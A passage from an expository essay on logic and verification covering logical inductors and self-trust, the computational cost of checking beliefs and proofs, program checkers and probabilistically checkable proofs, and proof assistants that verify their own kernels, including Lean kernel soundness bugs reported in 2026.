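A trader can profit from shares that never pay out individually. For example, PA proves G₀ ∨ Prov(G₀), where G₀ is Gödel's sentence, but if PA is sound it proves neither half. Suppose shares in G₀ cost 20 cents and shares in Prov(G₀) cost 30 cents, so ten of each cost $5. Once the prover lists the disjunction, at least one set of ten is worth $10 in every remaining assignment, so the trader has gained at least $5. If those prices never changed, the trader could repeat the purchase forever.

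Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every theory whose axioms a program can list. Their algorithm combines all efficient traders, each with every possible budget, into a single trader. On day n, it finds prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so the trader's total gains never exceed $1. If any individual efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so none of them can.

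### Coherence and belief in consistency

The theorems that follow assume that T is consistent. Those about T and the inductor itself also assume that T can represent computable functions.

Each price Pₙ(φ) approaches a limit P∞(φ), and the limits are coherent:

- If T proves φ, then P∞(φ) = 1.
- If T refutes φ, then P∞(φ) = 0.
- If T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P∞(φ ∨ ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

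If the price of φ kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high.

Prices can also approach 1 before the prover finds a proof. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, even if the prover needs far more than n days to prove φₙ. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying underpriced theorems and waiting for the proofs.

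This leads to a theorem about consistency. For any computable function f:

Pₙ("no derivation of a contradiction in T has f(n) symbols or fewer") → 1

Since T is consistent, it proves each of these statements by a finite check, though the check might take longer than the age of the universe. An inductor over PA also comes to believe such statements about any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, such as standard set theory if it is consistent. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of inconsistent theories, the inductor's price for "the nth theory is consistent" on day n approaches 0, even if the contradictions take far longer to find. A reasoner who assumed that every theory was consistent until proved otherwise would also believe the statements about consistent theories, but would miss the inconsistencies until the contradictions were found.

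A logical inductor need not become confident in Con(T) itself. If PA is sound, it neither proves nor refutes Con(PA), and the inductor's probability for any such sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The inductor becomes confident that no proof of a contradiction fits within any length limit set by a computable function, but it remains uncertain whether there is such a proof of any length. Because the limiting probability of Con(PA) is not 0, the inductor can be conditioned on Con(PA), which gives a logical inductor over PA with Con(PA) added.

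### The paradoxical sentence on the market

The theorem about current beliefs says that an inductor learns its own prices with increasing precision. Take a sequence of sentences φₙ that an efficient program can write out, bounds aₙ and bₙ that one can compute efficiently from the prices, and margins δₙ that shrink to zero. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that:

- if Pₙ(φₙ) is between aₙ and bₙ, and more than δₙ away from both, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
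- if Pₙ(φₙ) is outside this range by more than δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

The theorem promises nothing about prices within δₙ of a bound. The paradoxical sentences settle in this gap. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents":

χₙ ↔ Pₙ(χₙ) < ½

If the price were 45 cents or less on infinitely many of these days, χₙ would be true on each of them, so a trader could buy a share for at most 45 cents, wait for the prover to confirm the price, and gain at least 55 cents. If the price were instead 55 cents or more on infinitely many days, χₙ would be false on those days, and a trader could sell shares for at least 55 cents that would never pay out. Either trader would exploit the market, so the price leaves the range from 45 to 55 cents on only finitely many days. The same argument works for any narrower range around 50 cents, so the price approaches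 50 cents.

If a trader could buy a full share at any price below 50 cents and sell one at any price from 50 cents upwards, no price would be stable. The continuity rule excludes such traders by requiring every trader to reduce its orders gradually as the price nears its threshold, which guarantees a price at which the market can settle. The price ends up so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can find a reliable pattern in which side it falls on. The proportion of true sentences among χ₁, χ₂ and so on comes arbitrarily close to one half infinitely often.

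Unlike Christiano's reasoner, an inductor has an actual price for χₙ on day n. That price is either below ½ or not, so χₙ is either true or false. The prover eventually calculates the price and so proves or disproves χₙ, and later prices of χₙ approach $1 or $0 accordingly.

### Trusting later beliefs

Let f(n) be a day later than n, chosen by a function that is not too hard to compute, and let Eₙ be the inductor's expected value on day n for an uncertain quantity. For any sequence φₙ that an efficient program can write out, the difference between today's price and the expected later price disappears:

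Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)] → 0

This is an approximate form of van Fraassen's averaging rule, but it is not enough for trust. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) describe a reasoner that is 50% confident of φ. It expects to work out later whether φ is true, and then to assign φ credence 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. Its expected later credence is 50%, as the rule requires, yet it does not trust its future self.

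The self-trust theorem rules this out. Let Sₙ be a gradual switch that is 0 if the later price P_f(n)(φₙ) is at most pₙ, 1 if it is at least pₙ + δₙ, and in between otherwise. Let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then, up to an error that shrinks to zero:

Eₙ[1(φₙ) × Sₙ] ≥ pₙ × Eₙ[Sₙ]

Dividing both sides by Eₙ[Sₙ] shows that if the inductor were told it will later give φₙ a probability above pₙ, it would now give φₙ a probability of at least about pₙ. In the perverse example with pₙ = 0.9, the left side before division is 0 and the right side is 0.45, so the inequality fails. The division is informative only if Eₙ[Sₙ] does not shrink to zero along with the approximation error. The theorem is therefore of little use for later beliefs that the inductor considers increasingly unlikely.

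The switch has to be gradual because of sentences like "my later probability for this sentence will be below ½". This sentence is false if its later probability is ½ or more, so a reasoner that could condition on exactly that condition being met should not defer to its later self. Spohn mentions Brian Skyrms's interval version of Reflection, in which the present credence, given that the later credence falls in an interval, should fall in that interval too. The same sentence is a counterexample when the interval runs from ½ to 1.

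### How much the theorems deliver

The theorems describe what happens in the long run and guarantee nothing about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function f(φ, ε) gives a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε whenever φ is a theorem. If there were one, a program could decide whether any φ is provable by running two searches at once:

1. Look for a proof of φ.
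2. Look for a number b and a day later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is 1 − 1/b or less.

If φ is provable, only the first search succeeds. If it is not, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. The two searches would together decide provability, which no program can do for a theory like PA. A logical inductor also remains one after arbitrary changes to its prices on the first billion days, so meeting the criterion is no evidence that today's prices are sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's runtime "abysmal".

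The assumption that T is consistent matters even more. If T is inconsistent, the prover eventually lists theorems that rule out every assignment of "true" and "false". From then on, no assignment remains in which a trader could have made a profit, so every market meets the criterion, including one that prices 0 = 1 at 90 cents forever. Someone who doubts T's consistency therefore cannot appeal to the theorem that an inductor over T comes to believe in it. The inductor's confidence is more like a mathematician's confidence in PA after a century without a contradiction. That record is empirical evidence of consistency, but it proves nothing about derivations that nobody has examined.

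Self-trust also depends on the assumption that the machine runs the algorithm correctly, much like Briggs's condition that people will learn only truths and update properly. P_f(n) is the probability the algorithm would assign if it ran correctly. If a fault changed the machine's memory before day f(n), the computer equivalent of taking LSQ, the theorem would still hold for the algorithm but not for the machine's output.

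I think logical induction replaces the problem for agents more than it solves it. A logical inductor avoids the Löbian obstacle because it never asserts that everything it will believe is true. It expects its later judgements to be about as reliable as their probabilities suggest, which is probably all that people can expect of theirs. But if an agent is only 99.9% confident in each self-modification, the risk of error accumulates, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to avoid by using proofs.

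The theorem also covers only the same inductor on a later day. A successor with a different design would need a separate argument. An inductor also does not choose actions. To choose, an agent has to consider what would happen if it did things that it will not do. If it can prove that it will not do them, their probability goes to 0, and the theorems do not guarantee that probabilities conditional on them are reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to asking what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. In 1993 a mathematician would have talked about unusual elliptic curves, but now that the theorem has been proved, 1 = 2 is also a logically valid answer. Demski and colleagues later tried to connect logical induction with decisions in an extension that remains unfinished.

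## What checking costs: belief sets, derivations and computations

No computer can achieve full coherence, but some checks on reasoning take little computation. The amount depends on whether the system is checking a written derivation, a set of beliefs or the output of a computation.

### Derivations are cheap to check, belief sets are not

If each line of a derivation names its rule and the earlier lines it uses, the time needed to check the derivation is roughly proportional to its length. For modus ponens, a checker only has to compare the line with two earlier ones. If the references are missing, the checker has to search for the earlier lines, which takes longer but is still feasible. In *The Lengths of Proofs*, Pudlák (1998) counts something as a proof only if a computer can check it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the proof's length. He compares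 the memory required to the blackboard in a lecture, where each lemma has to stay up until its last use.

Testing whether beliefs are consistent is harder, even for propositional beliefs, which combine simple statements using "and", "or", "not" and "if". Such beliefs are consistent if some way of labelling the simple statements true or false makes every belief true. The alarm example has two simple statements, so its truth table has four rows. A table for n simple statements has 2ⁿ rows.

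This problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, and here the evidence is a suitable labelling. "Complete" means every other problem in NP translates efficiently into this one, so a fast general method for testing consistency would solve them all quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*.

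Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, objected to philosophers' idealised standards by asking how rational a creature must be to count as having beliefs at all. In a 1986 book with the same title, he imagined a computer that checks each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. He gave it 20 billion years, a common estimate of the age of the universe at the time, and claimed that 138 logically independent beliefs would defeat it. The arithmetic is:

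- Rows: 2¹³⁸ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁴¹
- Time per row: 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres ÷ 3 × 10⁸ metres per second ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds
- Total: about 2 × 10¹⁸ seconds, or roughly 60 billion years

Beliefs that are all logically independent of one another are automatically consistent. The work needed to check a set of beliefs for consistency depends on how many independent simple statements the beliefs are built from.

The calculation rules out truth tables, but there are better methods. *Credimus* (2017) notes that programs for this problem, known as SAT solvers, perform remarkably well on a wide range of real data. Some kinds of belief are also easy to test. The alarm premises p, p → q and ¬q are "Horn clauses", which say that certain statements together imply another, or that they are not all true. A program can test these premises without a truth table by starting with p, marking q as true because p implies it,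 and finding that this conflicts with ¬q.

NP-completeness is also a claim about how the computation needed grows with the size of the problem, so it does not show that any particular set of beliefs is hard to test. Scott Aaronson makes a related point about knowledge in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). A person can know that 43 × 37 = 1591 without being able to name the factors of 1591. He suggests describing what people know by the infinite families of questions they can answer quickly, such as multiplication problems, rather than by individual answers.

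People save effort by checking only some of their beliefs against each other. Cherniak (1983) argues that human memory stores beliefs in compartments and that people often miss connections between beliefs in different compartments. Someone could keep p and p → q in one compartment and ¬q in another, and find no contradiction in either.

Showing that propositional beliefs are inconsistent can also be hard, because the derivation of a contradiction may be very long. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow proved in 1979 that a proof system with polynomial-length proofs of all valid propositional formulas exists only if NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt. The length of a derivation also depends on the rules of inference. Take the beliefs that each of n + 1 pigeons is in one of n holes and that no hole contains two pigeons. In 1985 Armin Haken showed that deriving a contradiction from these beliefs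 by resolution, a rule that many automated provers use, takes a number of steps exponential in n. Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that a derivation using ordinary axioms and modus ponens needs only polynomially many symbols.

Beliefs that use "for all" and "there is" can be harder still:

| Kind of belief | Example | Testing consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Horn clauses | "If the alarm rang, the guard woke" | Polynomial time |
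| Propositional | "The guard woke or the alarm failed" | NP-complete |
| First-order, with properties but no relations | "Every guard sleeps lightly" | Possible, but provably not in polynomial time |
| First-order, with relations | "Every guard trusts some other guard" | No general procedure |

For full first-order logic, a search for a contradiction eventually finds one if it exists, but may run forever if it doesn't. Inconsistency therefore always has finite evidence, whereas for propositional beliefs it is consistency that has short evidence.

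In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, Gödel asked about a task between these: deciding whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols. He thought it quite possible that a machine could do this in time proportional to n or n². One could then choose n so large that if the machine found no proof, further thought would be pointless. Machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing axioms. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, points out that the task is NP-complete, so if Gödel were right, every problem in NP would have a fast solution. Buss argues that he was wrong because discovering mathematics is inherently difficult for people and machines alike. This argument rests on experience and does not prove that a fast method is impossible.

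### What refusing to assume consistency costs

A fast checking procedure helps little if the derivation is enormous. In 1936 Gödel announced that stronger systems of arithmetic give some theorems drastically shorter proofs, but he never published a proof. He measured a proof's length by its number of steps, and Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof for that measure.

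If one counts symbols instead, the argument is short. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971), in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*, needed only two pages. Let T be a consistent theory with enough arithmetic, and add Con(T) as an axiom. However fast a computable function f grows, T has a theorem whose shortest proof in T is longer than f(k), where k is the length of its shortest proof in the extended theory. To see why, suppose that some increasing f were an exception:

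1. Take any sentence B. The extended theory has a short proof of "Con(T) or B", which states Con(T) and then weakens it. Its length is easy to calculate.
2. T proves "Con(T) or B" exactly when T with the axiom ¬Con(T) proves B.
3. By the assumption about f, if T proves "Con(T) or B" at all, it has a proof below a length we can calculate. We could search every text up to that length.
4. We could therefore decide, for every B, whether T with ¬Con(T) proves it. No program can do that, because this theory is consistent and contains enough arithmetic.

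Pudlák's bounded consistency statements provide explicit examples. One is the statement that no derivation of a contradiction in T has N symbols or fewer, where N is 10¹⁰⁰. This follows in a few lines if Con(T) is an axiom, but without that axiom, Buss reports, the shortest proof in a suitable formalisation has at least about N/(log N)² symbols, up to a constant factor. That is around 10⁹⁵, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

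The two-case argument behind the simple selector still gives a short proof in T that this enormous proof exists. That short proof is enough for an agent that may act on Prov(A), such as Weaver's machine, but an agent that must prove A itself needs the enormous one.

A stronger theory can shorten proofs even if it proves nothing new about the subject. Gödel–Bernays set theory adds classes to the usual theory of sets, ZF, but proves exactly the same statements about sets. Let N be a tower of n twos, which for n = 5 is a number with 19,729 digits. Pudlák shows that if ZF is used to prove that no derivation of a contradiction in ZF has N symbols or fewer, the length of the proof is at least some fixed power of N. Gödel–Bernays set theory can prove the same statement in at most a fixed power of n symbols. In *Speedup for Presburger Arithmetic*, Daoud and Pakhomov (2025) study large differences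 in proof length between two natural ways of choosing axioms for arithmetic with addition alone.

None of this is a reason to believe Con(T), because any axiom that T does not already prove has a similar effect. If T is sound, adding the false axiom ¬Con(T) also shortens some proofs by more than any computable function. The long proofs are a drawback only for people who already have good grounds for thinking T consistent. Pudlák acknowledges that the lower bounds for strong theories concern artificial statements. Nobody has shown that an ordinary mathematical theorem needs an infeasibly long proof in ZF.

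### Freivalds' test

For some computations, a check can be much cheaper than repeating the work. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found one for matrix multiplication. Suppose a program claims that the product of A and B is C:

| A | B | Claimed C | True product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 | 5 6 | 19 22 | 19 22 |
| 3 4 | 7 8 | 43 51 | 43 50 |

The checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If r is (1, 1), then Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93). But Cr is (41, 94), so the claim is false. There are four possible choices of r:

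| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

The test never rejects a correct product, and it catches a wrong one at least half the time, whatever the size of the matrices. If a column of C contains an error, the choices of r can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in the corresponding entry. Changing that entry changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr by the errors in the column, so the difference cannot be zero for both, and at least one r in each pair exposes the error. With independent choices of r, the chance of missing an error k times in a row is at most 1/2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for k = 20.

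For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method needs a billion multiplications. One run of the test needs about three million operations of similar size, so 20 runs need about 60 million. The test assumes that r is random and that whoever produced C could not predict it. If r were known in advance to be (1, 0), for example, errors could be placed in the second column without being detected. The test also assumes that the checker does the much smaller calculation correctly. Of the five questions at the start, the test answers the one about truth, for a single result. It does not show whether the steps that led to that result were valid.

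### Questioning a program about its own answer

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalised this idea. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) describes their program checker as a randomised, polynomial-time procedure that can run the program P on any input but cannot look inside it. Given an input x, the checker must do two things with high probability:

- accept, if P is correct on every input;
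- reject, if P's answer on x is wrong.

If P is right about x but wrong elsewhere, either verdict is allowed.

Suppose P decides whether two networks of points and lines, G and H, are the same apart from the names of their points. If P answers "same", the checker asks P further questions to work out which point of G matches which point of H, then verifies the match directly. If P answers "different", the checker secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the names of its points, and asks P whether the shuffled network is the same as G. If G and H do differ, a correct program answers "same" when the checker chose G and "different" when it chose H. But if G and H are the same, the shuffled network doesn't reveal which one the checker chose, so P gives the expected answer only half the time. After 20 rounds, the chance that a wrong answer of "different" goes undetected is less than one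 in a million.

Asking P whether its answer is right would be useless, because a faulty program can also output "yes", just as an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency. Running P again on the same input may only repeat the error. The checker works because the result of its coin toss is hidden from P. Although it queries P, it counts as an external check because it rejects wrong answers without assuming that P is reliable. It assumes that the coin is fair, that its own code is correct, and that P behaves as a fixed program during the queries. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker's own work to take much less time than P's, so that it could not be a second copy of P with the same bug. Like Freivalds' test, it checks whether one answer is correct.

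According to *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (2015), checkers exist for the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory, the hardest solvable in exponential time, and problems equivalent to counting the true/false assignments that satisfy a formula. A problem can have a checker only if both its "yes" and its "no" answers have evidence that a computer can verify in exponential time. Checkers therefore probably don't exist for the hardest problems in the class where only "yes" answers are guaranteed to have such evidence.

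It has long been an open question whether NP-complete problems have checkers. For consistency, "yes" answers are easy to check. If P reports that a set of beliefs is consistent, the checker runs P again with the first simple statement set to true, fixes that statement as true or false depending on the result, and repeats this for the remaining statements until it has a complete labelling to test. The "no" answers are the obstacle, because the standard way to verify them through questioning requires something that can count the labellings that make all the beliefs true, which seems to be harder than deciding whether there are any.

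Engineers often ask the solver for a derivation as well as an answer. *Industrial-Strength Formally Certified SAT Solving* (2009) describes a program that checks a SAT solver's derivations. The program's developers used a proof assistant to prove it correct. This small checker was much easier to verify than the solver would have been, and the solver can change without affecting the guarantee. However, the derivation may be exponentially long, as in the pigeon example.

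Another option is to compare several programs. *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* considers a set of programs in which at least one is always right, but we don't know which. If they all agree on an input, their answer must be correct. If they disagree, an efficient procedure can find the right answer by querying them, even for some problems that probably have no checker. Assuming that at least one program is right is weaker than trusting a particular one, but the method fails if all of them make the same mistake.

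### Proofs that a reader can sample

A verifier may have to read an ordinary proof to the end. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) gives the example of a labelling that satisfies every condition except the last one checked. Probabilistically checkable proofs avoid this by spreading any error throughout the text. In 1992, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved the PCP theorem, which shows that proofs of statements in NP can be rewritten so that a verifier needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. The verifier always accepts a correct proof, and it rejects any supposed proof of a false statement at least half the time. Repeating the check reduces the remaining risk, as in Freivalds' test.

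A simple code shows how an error can spread. It encodes three bits, such as 101, as a table that records whether each of the eight possible selections of them contains an odd number of 1s. Changing the last bit changes the entry for every selection that includes it, which is half the table, so a reader who looks at one random entry has an even chance of noticing the change. The table's length grows exponentially with the length of the text, so the PCP theorem relies on more compact codes. The verifier also has to confirm, from a few entries, that the table follows the code and that the encoded labelling meets all the conditions, which is the hard part of the theorem.

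The verifier must choose which bits of the proof to read at random after the proof is fixed, and it must still read the statement in full. It then establishes, with high probability, that a valid proof of the statement exists, so the method answers the question about the whole chain. It cannot show that the premises are true, and someone must still produce the proof. Pudlák notes that these results concern how to check proofs and give no new information about how long proofs are. A theorem whose shortest proof has 10⁹⁵ symbols still cannot be proved in practice.

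### Proofs that grow with the computation

Incrementally verifiable computation, which Paul Valiant introduced in 2008, attaches a short proof to each stage of a long calculation. Suppose a program F doubles a number, and the calculation starts from 1. After two steps the result is 4, with a proof that two applications of F lead from 1 to 4. The third step gives 8, and the computer now proves both that F turns 4 into 8 and that the verifier accepts the previous proof for 4. The new proof therefore covers all three steps. The proofs don't get longer as the calculation continues, because each one only has to describe one application of F and one quick run of the verifier. Someone who receives the result of the millionth step only has to check the last proof.

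This method is secure only if it is computationally infeasible to find proofs of false statements that the verifier would accept. Such proofs exist because the method's proofs are too short to rule out every falsehood. The fact that the verifier accepted a proof for 4 therefore does not logically imply that two steps lead from 1 to 4. Inferring the second from the first resembles Prov(A) → A, but relies on a cryptographic assumption instead of a reflection principle. That assumption must also hold through every layer of proofs about earlier proofs.

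If it does hold, the final proof settles two of the five questions, because it shows that each step followed from the one before and that the machine carried out F as written. It cannot show that F was the right program to run, so the proof would still be valid if the machine had run a buggy F a million times.

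## Proof checkers verified with themselves

A check is only as reliable as the program that carries it out. Proof assistants such as HOL Light, Isabelle, Coq (now Rocq) and Lean check derivations, so a fault in one of them can undermine everything it has accepted. Their designers try to keep the part that users have to trust small. Some designers have also used a proof assistant to verify its own checker, or the checker of a closely related system.

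### What a kernel does

*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) traces the kernel design for proof assistants back half a century to Robin Milner, who created the programming language ML for building them. An ML program can declare an abstract type, a kind of data that only certain functions can create. In this design, "theorem" is an abstract type. One function applies modus ponens to existing theorems, and a few others apply the remaining rules. These functions form the kernel, and the rest of the program can produce a theorem only by calling them. A mistake in a search procedure outside the kernel may waste time, but it cannot create a false theorem. HOL Light's kernel has only about 400 lines of code.

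Lean stores each proof as an object, and its kernel checks that object against the statement. The objects take up a lot of memory, but a second program can check them again.

If the kernel works, every formal statement it accepts follows from the axioms. Anyone who concludes that a theorem is true also relies on:

- The axioms. Lean has three standard ones, but a proof can add others. Lean's Comparator, a tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources, therefore takes a list of permitted axioms.
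- The statement, including every definition it uses.
- The compiler that turned the kernel into machine code, the runtime system and the hardware.
- Whatever displays the verdict. The security company Trail of Bits, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), got Lean to show check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The fault was in a function that cuts pieces out of text, not in the kernel.

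The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of a misstated theorem in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem can seem to state that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. In Lean this is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, although no proof of it can pass. A mistake that made the statement too weak would be more dangerous, because then a proof could pass.

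### What a system can prove about its own checker

A checker for a logic L should never accept a proof of 0 = 1. One way to show that it never will is to prove that the program implements L, so that everything it accepts is derivable in L, and then prove that L is consistent.

A logic L can usually prove that its proof checker implements L. This means that if the checker accepts a proof of A, then A is provable in L, which does not give A itself, so neither Gödel's theorem nor Löb's rules out such a proof. But by Gödel's second theorem, L cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. A consistency proof carried out in L must therefore be about a weaker version of L or assume something that L does not prove.

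Using a proof checker to check a proof of its own correctness looks circular, because a faulty checker might accept a faulty proof. The risk is small for honest mistakes, since the fault would have to affect the particular steps that the proof uses, but it is larger if whoever writes the proof is looking for faults to exploit. Much of the benefit comes from attempting the proof, because whoever writes it gets stuck wherever the code departs from the rules.

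### HOL Light, Milawa, Candle and Coq

John Harrison (2006), in *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light*, approached Gödel's limit from both sides. He described HOL Light's kernel in detail within HOL Light, leaving out the rules for introducing definitions, and proved two theorems:

- HOL Light proves its logic consistent if one removes the axiom of infinity, which provides an infinite set. Without that axiom every type can stand for a finite set, and the full logic can describe all of these sets together.
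- With an extra axiom that provides a far larger infinite set than the logic can otherwise construct, HOL Light proves its full logic consistent.

Neither proof establishes the consistency of the logic it uses. But all three versions of the logic have the same rules of inference, so an error in one of those rules would probably have blocked both proofs.

Jared Davis's prover Milawa starts with a simple kernel and replaces it with more powerful ones. Before each replacement, Milawa must prove that whatever the new checker accepts also has a proof that the original would accept. This is much like Weaver's extra licence for agents, because Milawa relies on Prov(A) without first proving Prov(A) → A. Davis and Magnus Myreen (2015) then verified Milawa in another proof assistant, HOL4. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound and that its 1,700-line kernel implements that logic, and they combined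 this with a verification of the system that runs the kernel, down to the machine code. HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's, so Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, but the result depends on HOL4 being sound.

Candle, which Myreen, Ramana Kumar and two colleagues presented in 2022, is a verified clone of HOL Light. It runs on CakeML, a version of ML whose compiler has a correctness proof in HOL4. The main theorem about Candle, also proved in HOL4, covers the machine code and guarantees that every theorem Candle produces is valid in higher-order logic. Because HOL4 uses essentially the same logic, the proof has to assume a universe of sets large enough to interpret that logic, and HOL4 cannot prove that one exists.

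In Coq a proof is a kind of program, and no fully evaluated program has the form that a proof of a contradiction would need, so Coq is consistent if evaluation always finishes. In the 1990s Bruno Barras proved in Coq that evaluation finishes for a core part of Coq's logic, and verified a checker for that part. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues verified a checker for most of the actual kernel, but they had to assume that evaluation finishes. They had good reason to check the code, because people had been finding about one critical bug in Coq every year.

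### Lean in Lean

Lean's logic is strong. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) recounts that this logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory extended with infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals" is. These cardinals are infinite sizes so large that standard set theory cannot prove they exist. The paper also says that Lean and the extended set theory prove the same statements about numbers and sets of numbers. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) shows that even a small part of Lean's logic, with the law of excluded middle, proves that the set theory ZF is consistent. But if Lean proved that the extended set theory is consistent, it would in effect prove its own consistency.

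Mario Carneiro also wrote the checker described in *Lean4Lean* (2024). It is written in Lean and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. *Lean4Lean* proves parts of the kernel correct, and the work exposed one soundness bug. As of August 2026, the consistency proof still did not cover inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of a natural number.

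Another Lean developer, Joachim Breitner, first tried a different approach. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) distinguishes a verified checker, which comes with a general proof that it accepts only good proofs, from a "verifying" checker, which justifies each step in a simpler logic as it goes. With a verifying checker, no one has to prove anything about the checker as a whole. Breitner's verifying checker could handle a large part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

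His next checker, con-leche, is verified. The AI model Claude wrote both the program and its proof under his close supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, assuming the theory is consistent. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

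The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, so users still rely on that kernel for one proof. They also rely on Lean's compiler. To reduce the risk from compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to also be in Rust's, so running both versions protects against it.

### Fallenstein and Kumar's reflection principle

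Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar (2015) wanted a prover to do more than certify its own code. In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, they built a reflection principle into HOL4, "if φ is provable, then φ", with self-modifying agents in mind. By Löb's theorem, HOL4 cannot prove this for its own logic unless it already proves φ. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assumed a large cardinal, which provides a set big enough to serve as a model of higher-order logic. The argument then runs:

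1. Suppose that higher-order logic proves φ.
2. The rules of the logic are sound, so φ is true in the model.
3. φ means the same inside the model as outside it. (Their program proves this separately for each φ.)
4. So φ is true.

In the first step, φ has a proof that does not use the large cardinal. The stronger system can therefore validate proofs in ordinary higher-order logic but not its own proofs, just as PA with a reflection principle can validate only proofs in PA.

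For agents that build successors, Fallenstein and Kumar assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, which supports a technique they call "model polymorphism". As with the constant κ in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's construction, each agent can use the same rule as its successor, but it needs one more level of the hierarchy to endorse the successor's proofs than the proofs themselves need. Their contribution was mostly practical, since HOL4 checks each instance of this principle, whereas earlier work on the Löbian obstacle described such agents on paper.

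### Kernel bugs in 2026

On 25 July 2026, Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a recent version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. But the disproof exploited a bug. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

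*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains why both checkers accepted the proof. In Lean, the definition of a new type can nest that type inside another, as when each branch of a tree contains a list of smaller trees. To process such a definition, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. Some arguments were missing from this auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked them, and they could contain an invalid expression. Nanoda did check those arguments, but an unrelated bug made it accept the expression Kumar's proof used. Nanoda's bug had been reported and fixed a week before the Lean report, but Kumar had run the older version. Carneiro's checker had the same bug as the official kernel because he had copied this part of its design. De Moura thinks that completing the verification would have exposed it.

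This was one of several bugs in Lean's kernel that came to light that summer. Lean's release notes (2026), de Moura's postmortem and Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* give the details:

| Fault in the kernel | Who found it | Did other checks stop the false proofs? |
|---|---|---|
| Stray variables in some definitions | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, if the checking ran separately from the untrusted code |
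| Unchecked arguments in nested types | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Not an outdated nanoda, which had its own bug |
| Several further programming mistakes | Daniel Selsam at OpenAI, with an AI specialised in cybersecurity | Yes, nanoda rejected all of them |
| Confusion between expressions with the same numerical fingerprint | Not stated | Yes, if the checker worked out the type's induction rule for itself |

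Running the same checker again would not have caught the fingerprint bug, because affected kernels built the same faulty induction rule for a new type when they rechecked the exported proof. This was a shared error, like the bug that Carneiro's checker inherited.

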